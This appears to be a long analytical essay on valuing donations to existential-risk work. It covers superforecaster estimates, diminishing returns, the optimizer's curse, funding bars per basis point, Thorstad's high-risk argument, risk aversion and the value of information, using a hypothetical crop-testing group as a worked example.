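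That error matters more for the superforecasters, whose low figure depended partly on their doubts about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Without that assumption, the same people put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225%. The later question did not ask specifically about extinction caused by AI, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a donor who expects powerful AI within a few decades should not use 0.38%. Experts who answered the same question gave 6%, so differing expectations about timing explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

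Debate did little to narrow the gap between the two medians. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite rewards for good arguments. A donor who finds both medians equally credible can average them, because the expected effect is proportional to the baseline. The average is about 1.7%, most of which comes from the experts' figure, and it gives a cost of $120,000 per microprobability.

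Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this.

Scaling the estimated risk reduction in proportion to the total risk also assumes that a higher risk is no harder to reduce by the same fraction. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% because safety research seems hopeless should not also assume that a small group removes 1/2,000 of that risk.

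### How much others have already spent

The invented group's chain leaves out earlier spending, but the value of its work probably depends on what researchers already know. A common assumption is that progress grows with the logarithm of *S*, the total spent on the problem so far. Progress is then *a* ln *S* plus a constant, where *a* measures how much risk the field can remove for a given proportional increase in spending. The derivative is *a*/*S*, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to past spending, as in ALLFED's model.

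A whole grant *g* adds *a* ln(1 + *g*/*S*). Suppose the invented group's 0.5 microprobabilities is right for a field that has already received $10 million. Then *a* is about 5.2 microprobabilities, and the cost at other levels of past spending follows from the formula. The last column shows what happens if progress grows with the square root of spending instead:

| Past spending on the problem | Cost per microprobability, logarithm | Cost per microprobability, square root |
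|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $470,000 | $970,000 |
| $10 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $100 million | $19 million | $6.2 million |

Logarithmic returns favour neglected problems. Suppose extinction from AI is five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, but donors have spent 50 times as much on reducing the AI risk. If doubling the spending removes the same proportion of either risk, the next dollar reduces the risk of extinction ten times as much when spent on nuclear war. But a problem may be neglected because people have looked at it and found little they could do, in which case doubling the spending would remove little of the risk.

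The logarithm follows from a simple model of research. A field might have ten problems that cost about $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost about $100,000 each and ten that cost about $1 million each, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the cheapest solve the first ten for $100,000, the next ten for another $1 million and the last ten for another $10 million, so each tenfold increase in spending buys the same amount of progress.

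Owen Cotton-Barratt, who contributed to the AI model that Denkenberger adapted, found that returns to research are roughly logarithmic under three assumptions: the difficulty of problems varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. This holds whether researchers choose the easiest problems or the ones with the best ratio of benefit to cost, but returns diminish more slowly if they work on every problem at once. In one of his simulations, doubling the resources divided the value of the next unit by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would divide it by 2. He suspects that this difference is mostly an artefact, because the model doesn't allow research to open up new questions.

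Some historical evidence also fits the logarithmic model. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though there may be other reasons for it. Production costs also tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time output doubles, which fits the model if producers learn by making things.

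For small existential-risk groups, this evidence supports diminishing returns more strongly than it supports logarithmic returns in particular. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. He doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. If the square root is right, an extra dollar achieves ten times as much in a new field as in one with 100 times the spending, rather than the 100 times as much that the logarithm implies.

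The formula also requires the evaluator to estimate *a*. In medicine, Cotton-Barratt can estimate it from the observed rate of progress. If research spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in spending adds about 0.6 months. No comparable record of progress exists for existential risk.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as past spending. For a group that tests crops, the total might be $10 million if it covers only resilient foods, or far more if it includes ordinary agricultural research. If scientists elsewhere have already solved some of the cheap problems, counting only the money labelled as existential-risk work will make the area look more neglected than it is.

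### Replacement, key people and budgets that cannot be divided

Even in a neglected field, somebody else may do the same work later. Cotton-Barratt points out that average returns would be the right measure only if research that nobody did now could never happen later. Usually a group makes the research happen sooner. Suppose the invented group's plans stay useful for 20 years, and another team would have produced equally good ones ten years later. The group then deserves credit for half the benefit, which is the 50% in its chain. If the other team is two years behind, the share falls to 10% and the cost rises to $10 million per microprobability. If nobody else would ever do the work, the cost falls to $1 million.

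The estimate also depends on whether another donor would have funded the group. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a foundation would have paid for the group's year, and that the foundation will now spend its $1 million on a project half as effective. The donor's expected contribution is then 40% of 0.5 microprobabilities plus 60% of 0.25, or 0.35, which raises the cost to about $2.9 million per microprobability.

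Small groups often depend on one or two people, which makes their future harder to predict. If the invented group's chief scientist has a 10% chance of leaving each year, she has only a 59% chance of still being there after five years. A plan that depends on her staying all five years is therefore worth much less than the sum of five separate one-year estimates. The group's impact also depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have removed 0.2 microprobabilities a year in a university post at no cost to these donors, the group adds only 0.3 a year, at $3.3 million per microprobability.

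The budgets of such groups are also hard to divide. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations had one full-time employee, and half her salary might not have bought half of what the group achieved. ALLFED survived a halving of its budget, but below some level of funding a group closes, and the smooth curve of logarithmic returns is then the wrong model.

Suppose the invented group could do a reduced year's work for $700,000, removing 0.4 microprobabilities, but would close if it raised any less. Other donors have promised $650,000. The effect of the last $50,000 depends on what those donors would do with their money if the group closed. If their money would otherwise remove no risk, the last gift adds the full 0.4 microprobabilities, at a cost of $125,000 each. If they would spend it elsewhere and remove 0.3 microprobabilities, the last gift adds only 0.1, at $500,000 per microprobability.

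That is still a good price, but donors rarely know that their gift will be decisive. If the others' total is equally likely to be anywhere from $400,000 to $1 million, a gift of $100,000 has a one-in-six chance of saving the group. Its expected effect through survival is then about 0.067 microprobabilities, or $1.5 million per microprobability, before subtracting what the others' money would have done elsewhere. This is close to the group's average cost. When donors can't see who else will give, it is often more useful to ask whether the group as a whole is worth its budget than to estimate the effect of the next dollar.

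### The chance of doing harm

The invented group's chain has no term for harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that this kind of omission could reverse the conclusion about a whole class of projects. Many effective altruists believe that the distribution of projects' impact has a heavy tail, meaning that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than the average one. Kokotajlo and Oprea think the usual arguments for this also support a heavy tail of harmful projects.

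One of their own arguments is that an ambitious project, which has some chance of achieving a great deal, may crowd out a more capable team that would have succeeded. The loss is then as large as the success would have been. Another is that a project's effect is the product of many factors, which tends to produce extreme values. They also argue that someone who has not studied a project should be uncertain, over many orders of magnitude, about how much good or harm it would do.

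They conclude that evaluators should judge a class of projects by its worst members as well as its best. This contradicts the philosopher William MacAskill's claim that the value of a class is roughly the value of its best member. A class could do net harm even if almost every project in it does good.

Suppose the invented group's expected reduction of 0.5 microprobabilities comes entirely from a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 50 microprobabilities. If the group also has a 0.5% chance of increasing the risk by 50, perhaps by leading governments to rely on a crop that fails, the expected reduction falls to 0.25 and the cost doubles to $4 million per microprobability. If the chance of that harm is 1%, the expected reduction is zero. If it is 2%, the group raises the risk by an expected 0.5 microprobabilities a year, so donors should want it to close.

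The argument about multiplication is weaker than the one about crowding out. Multiplying positive numbers can produce a huge result but never a negative one, so the argument shows that effects may be large, not that they may be harmful. To show possible harm, an evaluator needs a specific way the project could backfire. Crowding out is one, although Kokotajlo and Oprea accept that it may be less likely than success. They leave a full assessment of the evidence outside the paper and put the burden of proof on anyone who denies the heavy tails. That may be fair in a philosophical debate, but a donor needs an estimate of how likely the harm is.

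Harm from existential-risk work often would not show up quickly. A group that made governments complacent about nuclear war, for example, could go on doing so for decades without anyone noticing. Another possible answer, that people choose projects for their benefits and can stop those that go wrong, is therefore less persuasive here than in fields where harm shows up quickly.

Harms, like benefits, should be compared with what would have happened otherwise. NunoSempere is concerned that people worried about AI helped create some of the leading AI companies, which could well have been a large harm. Yet the same engineers might otherwise have built similar systems at companies that cared less about safety. The evaluator has to estimate how much faster or more dangerous development became, and that estimate could make the field's past work look good or bad. For a group that tests crops, the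 possible harms are narrower, and it seems reasonable to put their probability well below that of the benefits.

### Choosing the estimate that looks best

Even if evaluators make no systematic mistakes, a donor who funds the group with the best estimate should expect it to achieve less than estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. In the paper's example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates are unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, according to a summary of the example.

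The effect can be very large when errors span orders of magnitude. Suppose a donor examines ten groups that all really cost $2 million per microprobability, and the estimates err on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The best-looking group will typically appear about 200 times as cost-effective as it is, at around $10,000 per microprobability. The problem gets worse as the donor examines more groups, but it is milder when the groups differ greatly in true value. That second result still holds after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of their figures.

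GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that donors should combine an estimate of a charity's effect with a prior, which is what they would expect of a comparable project before seeing the estimate. A restaurant with three perfect reviews is probably not better than one with 200 reviews that average 4.75 stars. Similarly, a rough estimate should move a donor only part of the way from the prior to the estimate.

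If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted inversely by their variances. For cost-effectiveness, this works better on a logarithmic scale. For example, an estimate 100 times the prior median is 2 orders of magnitude above it. If the standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude for the estimate and 1 for the prior, the estimate gets a weight of 1² / (1² + 1.5²), or about 0.31. The adjusted value is then 0.31 × 2 ≈ 0.62 orders of magnitude above the prior median, or only about 4 times the median.

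For the invented group, this would be the largest change so far. If the prior median for groups like it is $200 million per microprobability, its estimate of $2 million is 100 times better, and the adjusted median is about $49 million. A donor who maximises expected value needs the mean effect instead. The range of possible values is still wide, so the mean effect is about six times the median, which implies a cost of about $7.7 million per microprobability.

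Karnofsky concludes that donors should prefer well-supported estimates to shaky ones, but this depends partly on whether they compare medians or means. A second group could have an estimate of only 20 times the prior median, with an error of just half an order of magnitude. After adjustment, its median is 11 times the prior median, compared with 4 for the first group. But its mean is about 19 times the prior median, compared with about 26 for the first group. The first group, though more uncertain, has the higher expected value only because of an upper tail that nobody has checked.

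Many evaluators use a simpler adjustment and divide a doubtful estimate by a round number. Karnofsky objects that the size of this discount usually doesn't depend on how unreliable the estimate is or how far it is from the prior. With the standard deviations above, dividing by 3 is right for an estimate about 5 times the prior median, but an estimate 100 times that median needs to be divided by 24.

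The main objection to this adjustment is that the prior is itself a guess. A donor could compare the invented group with other existential-risk groups, with all charities or with agricultural research, and nobody has measured the average effect of any of these on existential risk. Karnofsky admits that reference classes are debatable and prefers to rely on an intuitive prior, because a formal one would leave out much of what he knows. Using an intuitive prior makes the adjustment hard for anyone else to check.

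The adjusted cost depends heavily on the guessed standard deviation of the prior. If it is half an order of magnitude instead of one, the invented group's adjusted median cost rises from $49 million to $126 million per microprobability. If it is two orders of magnitude, the cost falls to about $10 million. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry found similar sensitivity in health charities. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating a parasitic disease and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity would then spend $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, but $260 if they span one.

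The estimated risk reduction also depends on the shape of the prior. Karnofsky considers a claim of value *X*, in units of the prior's standard deviation, with an error as large as *X* itself. With a normal prior, the adjusted value is *X* / (*X*² + 1), so once *X* exceeds 1, a larger claim lowers the adjusted value. With a log-normal prior and a fixed error in orders of magnitude, a larger claim always raises it. Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting, but replied that real distributions may follow neither shape, since some projects do harm. For existential risk, where a few successes might account for most of the benefit, a prior with thin tails could lead evaluators to wrongly dismiss the best project.

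Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can partly correct for the optimizer's curse by estimating the prior from the whole set of options. A 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, notes that Smith and Winkler use this method. It works best when analysts know roughly how large the errors in the estimates are. If estimates for 30 existential-risk groups span four orders of magnitude, the spread could come from real differences or from errors, and there are no outcomes to separate the two.

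Abandoning the formula does not avoid the problem. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse* (2019) criticises the Bayesian remedy, but points out that informal choices also involve uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best option. A grantmaker who picks the most impressive of 50 applications by instinct can therefore be disappointed in the same way.

More evidence reduces the donor's dependence on the prior. If a second, independent evaluator with the same expected error also found the invented group to be 100 times better than the prior median, the adjusted median would rise from about 4 times the prior median to 9 times, and the cost would fall to about $23 million per microprobability. The gain is much smaller if the second evaluator reuses the first one's model, as happened with the two versions of ALLFED's model, because both estimates may contain the same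 error.

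## How cheap must a reduction in existential risk be to deserve funding?

The invented group lowers existential risk at a cost of $200 million per basis point. Whether a donor should fund it depends on their funding bar, the highest cost per basis point they would accept. Donors can set this bar by estimating what a basis point is worth, and estimates range from a few billion dollars to more than all the money in the world. They can also consider what else the money could buy, which often gives a bar in the millions or hundreds of millions of dollars.

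### What a basis point is worth to people alive today

Governments that regulate cars and factories already put a price on small risks of death. If people would pay an average of $1,180 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021.

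If extinction would kill 8 billion people, making it one basis point less likely saves 800,000 lives in expectation. At the American value of $11.8 million per life, those lives are worth $9.4 trillion. That value per life is too high for the whole world, because poorer people can pay less for safety. A value one sixth as large gives about $1.6 trillion. Counting only the roughly 330 million people in the United States, at the full American value, gives $390 billion. All these figures should be somewhat lower, since many people alive today would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. But even $390 billion is nearly 2,000 times the invented group's cost.

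Donors can save a life for far less than $11.8 million. SoGive, the charity evaluator, regards £5,000 per life as a good price, and 800,000 lives at that price come to £4 billion. A donor who cares only about people alive today, and would otherwise give to a charity that meets SoGive's standard, should therefore pay up to £4 billion for a basis point.

A commenter on SoGive's post pointed out that this comparison depends on when extinction might come. The commenter recalled that GiveWell treats a saved life as about 40 more years. If humanity has only five years left, saving a life adds an eighth as many years, so malaria net charities would have to save a life for £625 to be as cost-effective as they now seem.

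### Counting people who do not yet exist

SoGive also estimated what a basis point is worth if future lives count. It kept the price of £5,000 per life and varied the number of lives:

| Beings at stake | How long they could last | Later risk | Worth of one basis point this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | Not relevant | Not relevant | £4 billion |
| 10^14 | 800,000 years | Stays high | £30 billion |
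| 5 × 10^55 | 100 billion years | Stays high | £1.5 × 10^52 |
| 5 × 10^55 | 100 billion years | Falls almost to zero | £2.5 × 10^55 |

SoGive estimates that all the money in the world comes to between £10^13 and £10^14, so nobody could pay either of the two largest sums. Nearly all of the variation between the sums comes from the number of beings, which depends on how long civilisation lasts, how many beings live at once, and whether animals and digital minds count.

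Commenters questioned several of these choices. One noted that most ways humans could go extinct would leave other animals alive, so the loss shouldn't include those animals' lives. Another objected to basing a short future on how long mammal species typically last, because technology has removed most natural causes of extinction. A third suggested that human extinction would be a smaller loss if alien civilisations would fill the same space instead with lives of similar value.

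### Why high risk can lower the value of reducing it

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that preventing extinction becomes less valuable as the danger grows. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%.

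In this model, lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount *f* is worth *fv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century. A reduction of one basis point is worth 0.0005 centuries if the risk is always 20%, but 0.05 centuries if it is always 0.2%. It is worth less at the higher risk because extinction would probably follow within a few centuries anyway. If a century is worth 8 billion lives, and a donor can save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each, a one-basis-point reduction deserves funding if it costs less than $20 billion at the higher risk, or less than $2 trillion at the lower one.

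SoGive's estimates for a future in which risk stays high are far too large, because they treat a reduction in this century's risk as a reduction in every century's. SoGive calculated how far the risk in every century would have to fall for humanity to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting to the end, then divided the value of that chance by the size of the fall in basis points. If the 5 × 10^55 beings live at an even rate over 100 billion years, and the risk stays at one in six per century, the value of removing one basis point this century is about £1.5 × 10^47 under Ord's model, a hundred-thousandth of SoGive's figure. Even that is far too high, because an even rate puts 5 × 10^46 beings in the present century.

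People who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable usually assume that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, lowering this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *f* × *V*, where *V* is the value of the safe future that follows.

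Take a 20% risk and an action that lowers it by a tenth this century, to 18%. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%. The safe future is worth 999 centuries, so the second term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999, or about 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for this case, but his formula and table give 16.) Dividing by the 200 basis points removed, and again using 8 billion lives per century at $5,000 each, gives these bars:

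| Future risk per century | Value of the action, in centuries | Bar per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 0.1 | $20 billion |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 0.4 | $77 billion |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 16 | $3.2 trillion |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.01% | 160 | $32 trillion |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how that would happen. Greater unity, for example, might make governments care about everyone's safety. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most 20.

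He takes more seriously a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer and gain less from extra consumption. He objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it.

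*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument many donors find most important, that AI could end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that humanity would face the danger of superintelligent AI at most once, rather than every century. A benign superintelligence might then suppress the other risks too. Nobody knows how likely that is, but the probability need not be high to affect the result.

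Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that after two centuries the risk falls to one in a billion per century. Reducing risk by one basis point is then worth about 0.08 centuries in expectation, or 160 times its value under a permanent 20% risk. Thorstad accepts that even so small a chance can produce astronomical value on many assumptions. He answers that no single objection has to defeat the case, because several together can lower the estimate by many orders of magnitude. This is reasonable, but it leaves a donor depending on extremely small probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

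The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives a different reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that advanced technology might create a vast amount of welfare quickly, so the future could be enormously valuable even if humanity never becomes safe. Thorstad has also argued that future populations may stay small, since birth rates fall as countries grow richer. In a discussion opened by Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt answered that low birth rates are unlikely to last, because people who want more children will make up a growing share of the population. He added that some people want to create huge numbers of digital minds, and no clear group opposes doing so.

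In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán tested how much such assumptions matter. He modelled a relative reduction of 0.01% in each year's extinction risk for five years, which is a much smaller change than an absolute basis point. With constant risk and no growth in value, this was worth about four hours of the world as it is now. With a time of perils and value that grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled other planets, it was worth about 55,000 years. Adding a second perilous period reduced the value by only about a fifth under his default settings.

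Thorstad's argument matters a great deal for deciding whether existential risk should take priority over everything else, but less for a donor deciding whether to fund the invented group. Even if the risk stayed at 20% permanently, a reduction would be worth funding at up to $20 billion per basis point, which is 100 times the group's estimated cost.

### Why a fixed budget needs a lower bar

NunoSempere illustrates the difference between value and price with headphones. He estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, because it made him happier and more productive. He still wouldn't pay $6,000, because excellent headphones cost less than $500. A donor who could justify paying $4 billion to reduce existential risk by a basis point should likewise look for the cheapest way to do it.

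Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on reducing existential risk. One group can use $4 million at a cost of $20 million per basis point, another can use $6 million at $100 million per basis point, and the invented group can use any amount at $200 million per basis point. The funder should support the first two, which uses up the budget and sets the bar at $100 million per basis point. With $20 million, the funder could also support the invented group, and the bar would rise to $200 million. Neither result depends on whether a basis point is worth $4 billion or $4 trillion.

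One of SoGive's commenters asked why a funder in this position needs a bar, instead of ranking the projects and funding them in order until the money runs out. SoGive replied that a funder can also save the money. If everything on offer this year is expensive, a funder with a bar would wait for something better.

Rethink Priorities' median bar in 2022 was $500 million, a rough judgement about available projects. Its team also had a stricter bar of $100 million. Linch Zhang, one of Buhl's colleagues, had suggested $100 million to $1 billion based on a gut feeling about the field's grants. Buhl's estimate of $260 million for food pilots passed the median bar but not the stricter one. She later warned that the bars were probably out of date because the funding situation had changed. If donors have less money, they can fund only the cheaper projects and should lower the maximum they are willing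 to pay.

SoGive tentatively chose £750 million (about $1 billion), the median of the answers forum users had given. This was well below its own figure of £4 billion, and SoGive guessed that users had lowered their answers to account for uncertainty. A commenter had a better explanation: users were thinking about what current budgets could buy rather than what a basis point is worth. The answers also aren't independent. Zhang had called his numbers "very not robust" and worried that people would copy them, and SoGive included them in its table.

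People sometimes attribute a figure of $20 billion to the foundation Open Philanthropy. It comes from an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, described valuing the prevention of an existential catastrophe at $200 trillion. NunoSempere interprets the figure as a test of whether a project beats giving in global development. A project could pass that test even if other work reduced existential risk at a far lower cost.

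NunoSempere also proposed three bars of his own in the work for SoGive that he published in 2026. In the table, the last column gives the cost implied by mean effectiveness, which a donor who maximises expected value should use:

| Benchmark | Decision | Median cost per basis point | Cost implied by mean effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field spends all its money and removes all the risk | Fund eagerly if cheaper | $4.2 million | $3.5 million |
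| Technical AI safety research | Fund if cheaper | $27 million | $7.4 million |
| Humanity mounts the largest effort it could | Reject if dearer | $3.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

He calculates the lowest bar by dividing the field's wealth, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, by a total risk of 7% to 30%. His headline figure is the mean of the results, $5.4 million. If the money really could remove all the risk, funders should pay well above that average to remove the hardest parts, so he treats the figure only as a price they should be eager to pay. The figure also rises in proportion to the money available, which he estimated several years ago.

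The highest bar is based on the cost of employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at wages of $20,000 to $200,000, to reduce a 100% risk to zero. A project that costs more than this per basis point could not solve the problem even if the whole world paid for it. NunoSempere admits that a small donor who values the future more than most people do could logically still fund such a project, but he considers the high cost a strong warning of waste.

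For AI safety research, he guessed that the field had removed between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk, then divided its total cost by that reduction. The resulting range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, but the mean is an absurd $94 billion because in a few draws the field removed almost no risk. SoGive suspected that the field had removed more risk with fewer people than he assumed, and both changes would lower the cost per basis point.

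The invented group costs about seven times the median for AI safety research per unit of risk reduction. A donor who trusts that benchmark should fund AI safety instead, but the benchmark is at least as uncertain as the estimate for the group. It is also an average over past work, and the donor needs to know the cost of reducing risk with the next grant. Impact List's 2026 figure for AI safety is $1.2 million per microprobability, or $120 million per basis point, which is much closer to the invented group's cost.

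### Comparing the risk with nets and hens

A donor who has not committed the money to existential risk can also fund other causes. Rethink Priorities compared hypothetical existential-risk projects with the Against Malaria Foundation and with campaigns for farm animals. It valued only people who live within the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that the population stays near its present size or grows slightly. It found that to be ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets, a project must remove about 1.5 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion, which means it can cost at most about $670 million per basis point.

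A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Eight billion people over 150 years live 1.2 trillion years, so reducing the risk by one basis point saves 120 million years of life. At 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, $1,000 buys about 180 years of life, while the researchers estimate that it buys 19 healthy years when spent on nets. They required a tenfold advantage because they considered smaller differences too uncertain to mean much. Matching the nets would take only about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion, or $6.7 billion per basis point.

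By this calculation the invented group, at 5 basis points per $1 billion, buys 600 years of life per $1,000 and is about 31 times as cost-effective as nets. Campaigns to free hens from cages achieve the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000 if the donor accepts the organisation's estimates of how much hens can feel, and 73 if the donor uses much lower ones. The invented group is therefore about half as cost-effective as the campaigns under the organisation's estimates and about eight times as cost-effective under the lower ones.

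### What risk aversion changes

These comparisons assume that the donor cares only about expected value, but some donors strongly dislike the prospect of achieving nothing. Giving $1 million to the invented group has only a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, while spending the same sum on nets will almost certainly save lives.

One way to model this is to raise the probability of success to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1, the value of the grant to the invented group falls by a factor of about four, and its advantage over nets drops from 31 times to about 7 times. With a power of 1.25, nets are more cost-effective.

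The possibility of harm makes a larger difference. Suppose a grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and half that chance of causing it. The expected reduction is still 0.5 microprobabilities. But with a power of 1.1, the chance of success counts as only about 0.25 microprobabilities, while the chance of harm counts as 0.55, so the donor should prefer to do nothing.

Rethink Priorities found the same pattern when it modelled twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. If a project's effect, should it have one, was 45% likely to be an increase in risk, even slight aversion to having no effect or doing harm made the project worse than doing nothing. If the effect was 90% likely to be good, the project stayed worthwhile under small to moderate aversion, but most plausible projects of this kind were then less than ten times as cost-effective as bed nets.

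Under this kind of aversion, with a power of 1.1, a project looks about 1.6 times as cost-effective to one donor who gives $100 million as to each of a hundred donors who give $1 million, even though the money has the same effect. A donor can avoid this discrepancy by treating the change in probability as the result that matters, and disliking only uncertainty about whether the change is good or bad. In Rethink Priorities' models, reliable projects kept most of their value under this approach. Projects that were only 20% likely to have any effect, and 45% likely to raise the risk if they did, lost value and, under stronger aversion, usually became worse than doing nothing. Projects with only one of these weaknesses stayed worthwhile.

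Other donors are averse to terrible outcomes for the world, whoever causes or prevents them. They give existential risk more weight, because extinction is among the worst outcomes. For example, if a donor weights survival by the square of its probability and the risk is 10%, each basis point removed is worth 1.8 times as much to them as to a risk-neutral donor, so the most they should pay for it is also 1.8 times as high.

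## What is the value of information, and how is it calculated?

The value of information is the expected gain from having a finding before making a decision. It comes entirely from decisions that the finding changes. If a funder would make the same grant whatever an experiment showed, the experiment has no value for that decision, even if its result is surprising and correct.

### What it is worth to know for certain

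Suppose a funder has $20 million to spend on reducing existential risk. A safe use for the money costs $5 million per microprobability of risk removed, so it would remove 4. The alternative is a programme to scale up production of a crop that might survive a nuclear winter. The programme has a 10% chance of being good, in which case the $20 million would remove 20 microprobabilities. Otherwise the money would remove 1. The programme would remove 2.9 on average, so the funder chooses the safe use.

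Suppose the funder could find out for certain, before deciding, whether the programme is good. In 10% of cases the funder would switch to the programme and remove 20 microprobabilities, and in the other 90% would stay with the safe use and remove 4. The average is 5.6, compared with the 4 the funder would remove without the information, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 1.6 microprobabilities.

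Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research*, use EVPI to compare possible medical studies. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

EVPI = E[max *B*(*d*, *θ*)] − max E[*B*(*d*, *θ*)]

Here *θ* stands for the unknown facts, *d* is an option and *B* is the benefit of that option if the facts are *θ*. E takes the average over every possible *θ*, and max picks the best option. In the first term, the funder learns *θ* before choosing, so we find the benefit of the best option for each *θ* and then average those benefits. In the second term, the funder has to choose without knowing *θ*, and so picks the option with the highest average benefit.

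A Monte Carlo simulation can estimate both terms. The evaluator records each option's result in every round, averages the best result from each round, and subtracts the average result of the option with the highest average.

EVPI is the most that any study of the crop programme could be worth to this funder. Here it is 1.6 microprobabilities, or $8 million at the safe use's cost per microprobability. If a good programme removed only 3.9 microprobabilities, EVPI would be zero, because the funder would choose the safe use whatever a study found.

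Research usually settles only some of the unknowns. Suppose the programme is good only if the crop survives the cold, which has a 20% chance, and governments agree to grow it, which has an independent 50% chance. If the funder learns that the crop survives, the programme's average yield rises to 10.5 microprobabilities, which is 6.5 more than the safe use. There is a 20% chance of learning this, so finding out whether the crop survives is worth 1.3 microprobabilities. If the funder learns only that governments would agree, the average yield rises to 4.8, which is 0.8 more than the safe use. There is a 50% chance of learning this, so finding out whether governments would agree is worth 0.4. Health economists call this measure the expected value of partial perfect information, and a funder can use it to decide which uncertainty to study first.

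### What one imperfect experiment is worth

Real experiments sometimes give wrong results. Suppose the invented group offers to run a pilot that gives a positive result for 80% of good programmes and 10% of bad ones.

Out of 1,000 programmes like this, 100 would be good and 900 bad. The pilot would give a positive result for 80 of the good ones and 90 of the bad ones, so the chance of a positive result is 17%. After a positive result, the chance that the programme is good is 80 in 170, or about 47%, and its expected yield is about 9.9 microprobabilities. The funder switches to the programme and gains 5.9 microprobabilities over the safe use. After a negative result, the expected yield is only about 1.5, so the funder stays with the safe use and gains nothing. The value of the pilot is 17% of 5.9, or about 1.01 microprobabilities.

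This is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, give the general formula. With *X* as the data the study might produce, it is:

EVSI = E[max E[*B*(*d*, *θ*) | *X*]] − max E[*B*(*d*, *θ*)]

For each possible result *X*, the funder updates the expected benefit of every option and picks the best one. The first term averages the expected benefit of the chosen options over all possible results. EVSI can't exceed the value of perfect information about whatever the study investigates, and here the pilot's EVSI is 63% of the EVPI.

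A pilot can be informative and still have no value. If it detected 60% of good programmes and gave false positives for 40% of bad ones, a positive result would raise the chance that the programme is good from 10% to 14%. But the programme is worth choosing only if that chance is above about 16%, so the funder would ignore the result.

The value also depends on what the funder believed beforehand. The table applies the original pilot, with its 80% and 10%, to different starting beliefs:

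| Chance that the programme is good | Choice without the pilot | EVPI | EVSI of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Safe use | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | Safe use | 1.6 | 1.01 |
| 20% | Programme | 2.4 | 1.52 |
| 50% | Programme | 1.5 | 0 |

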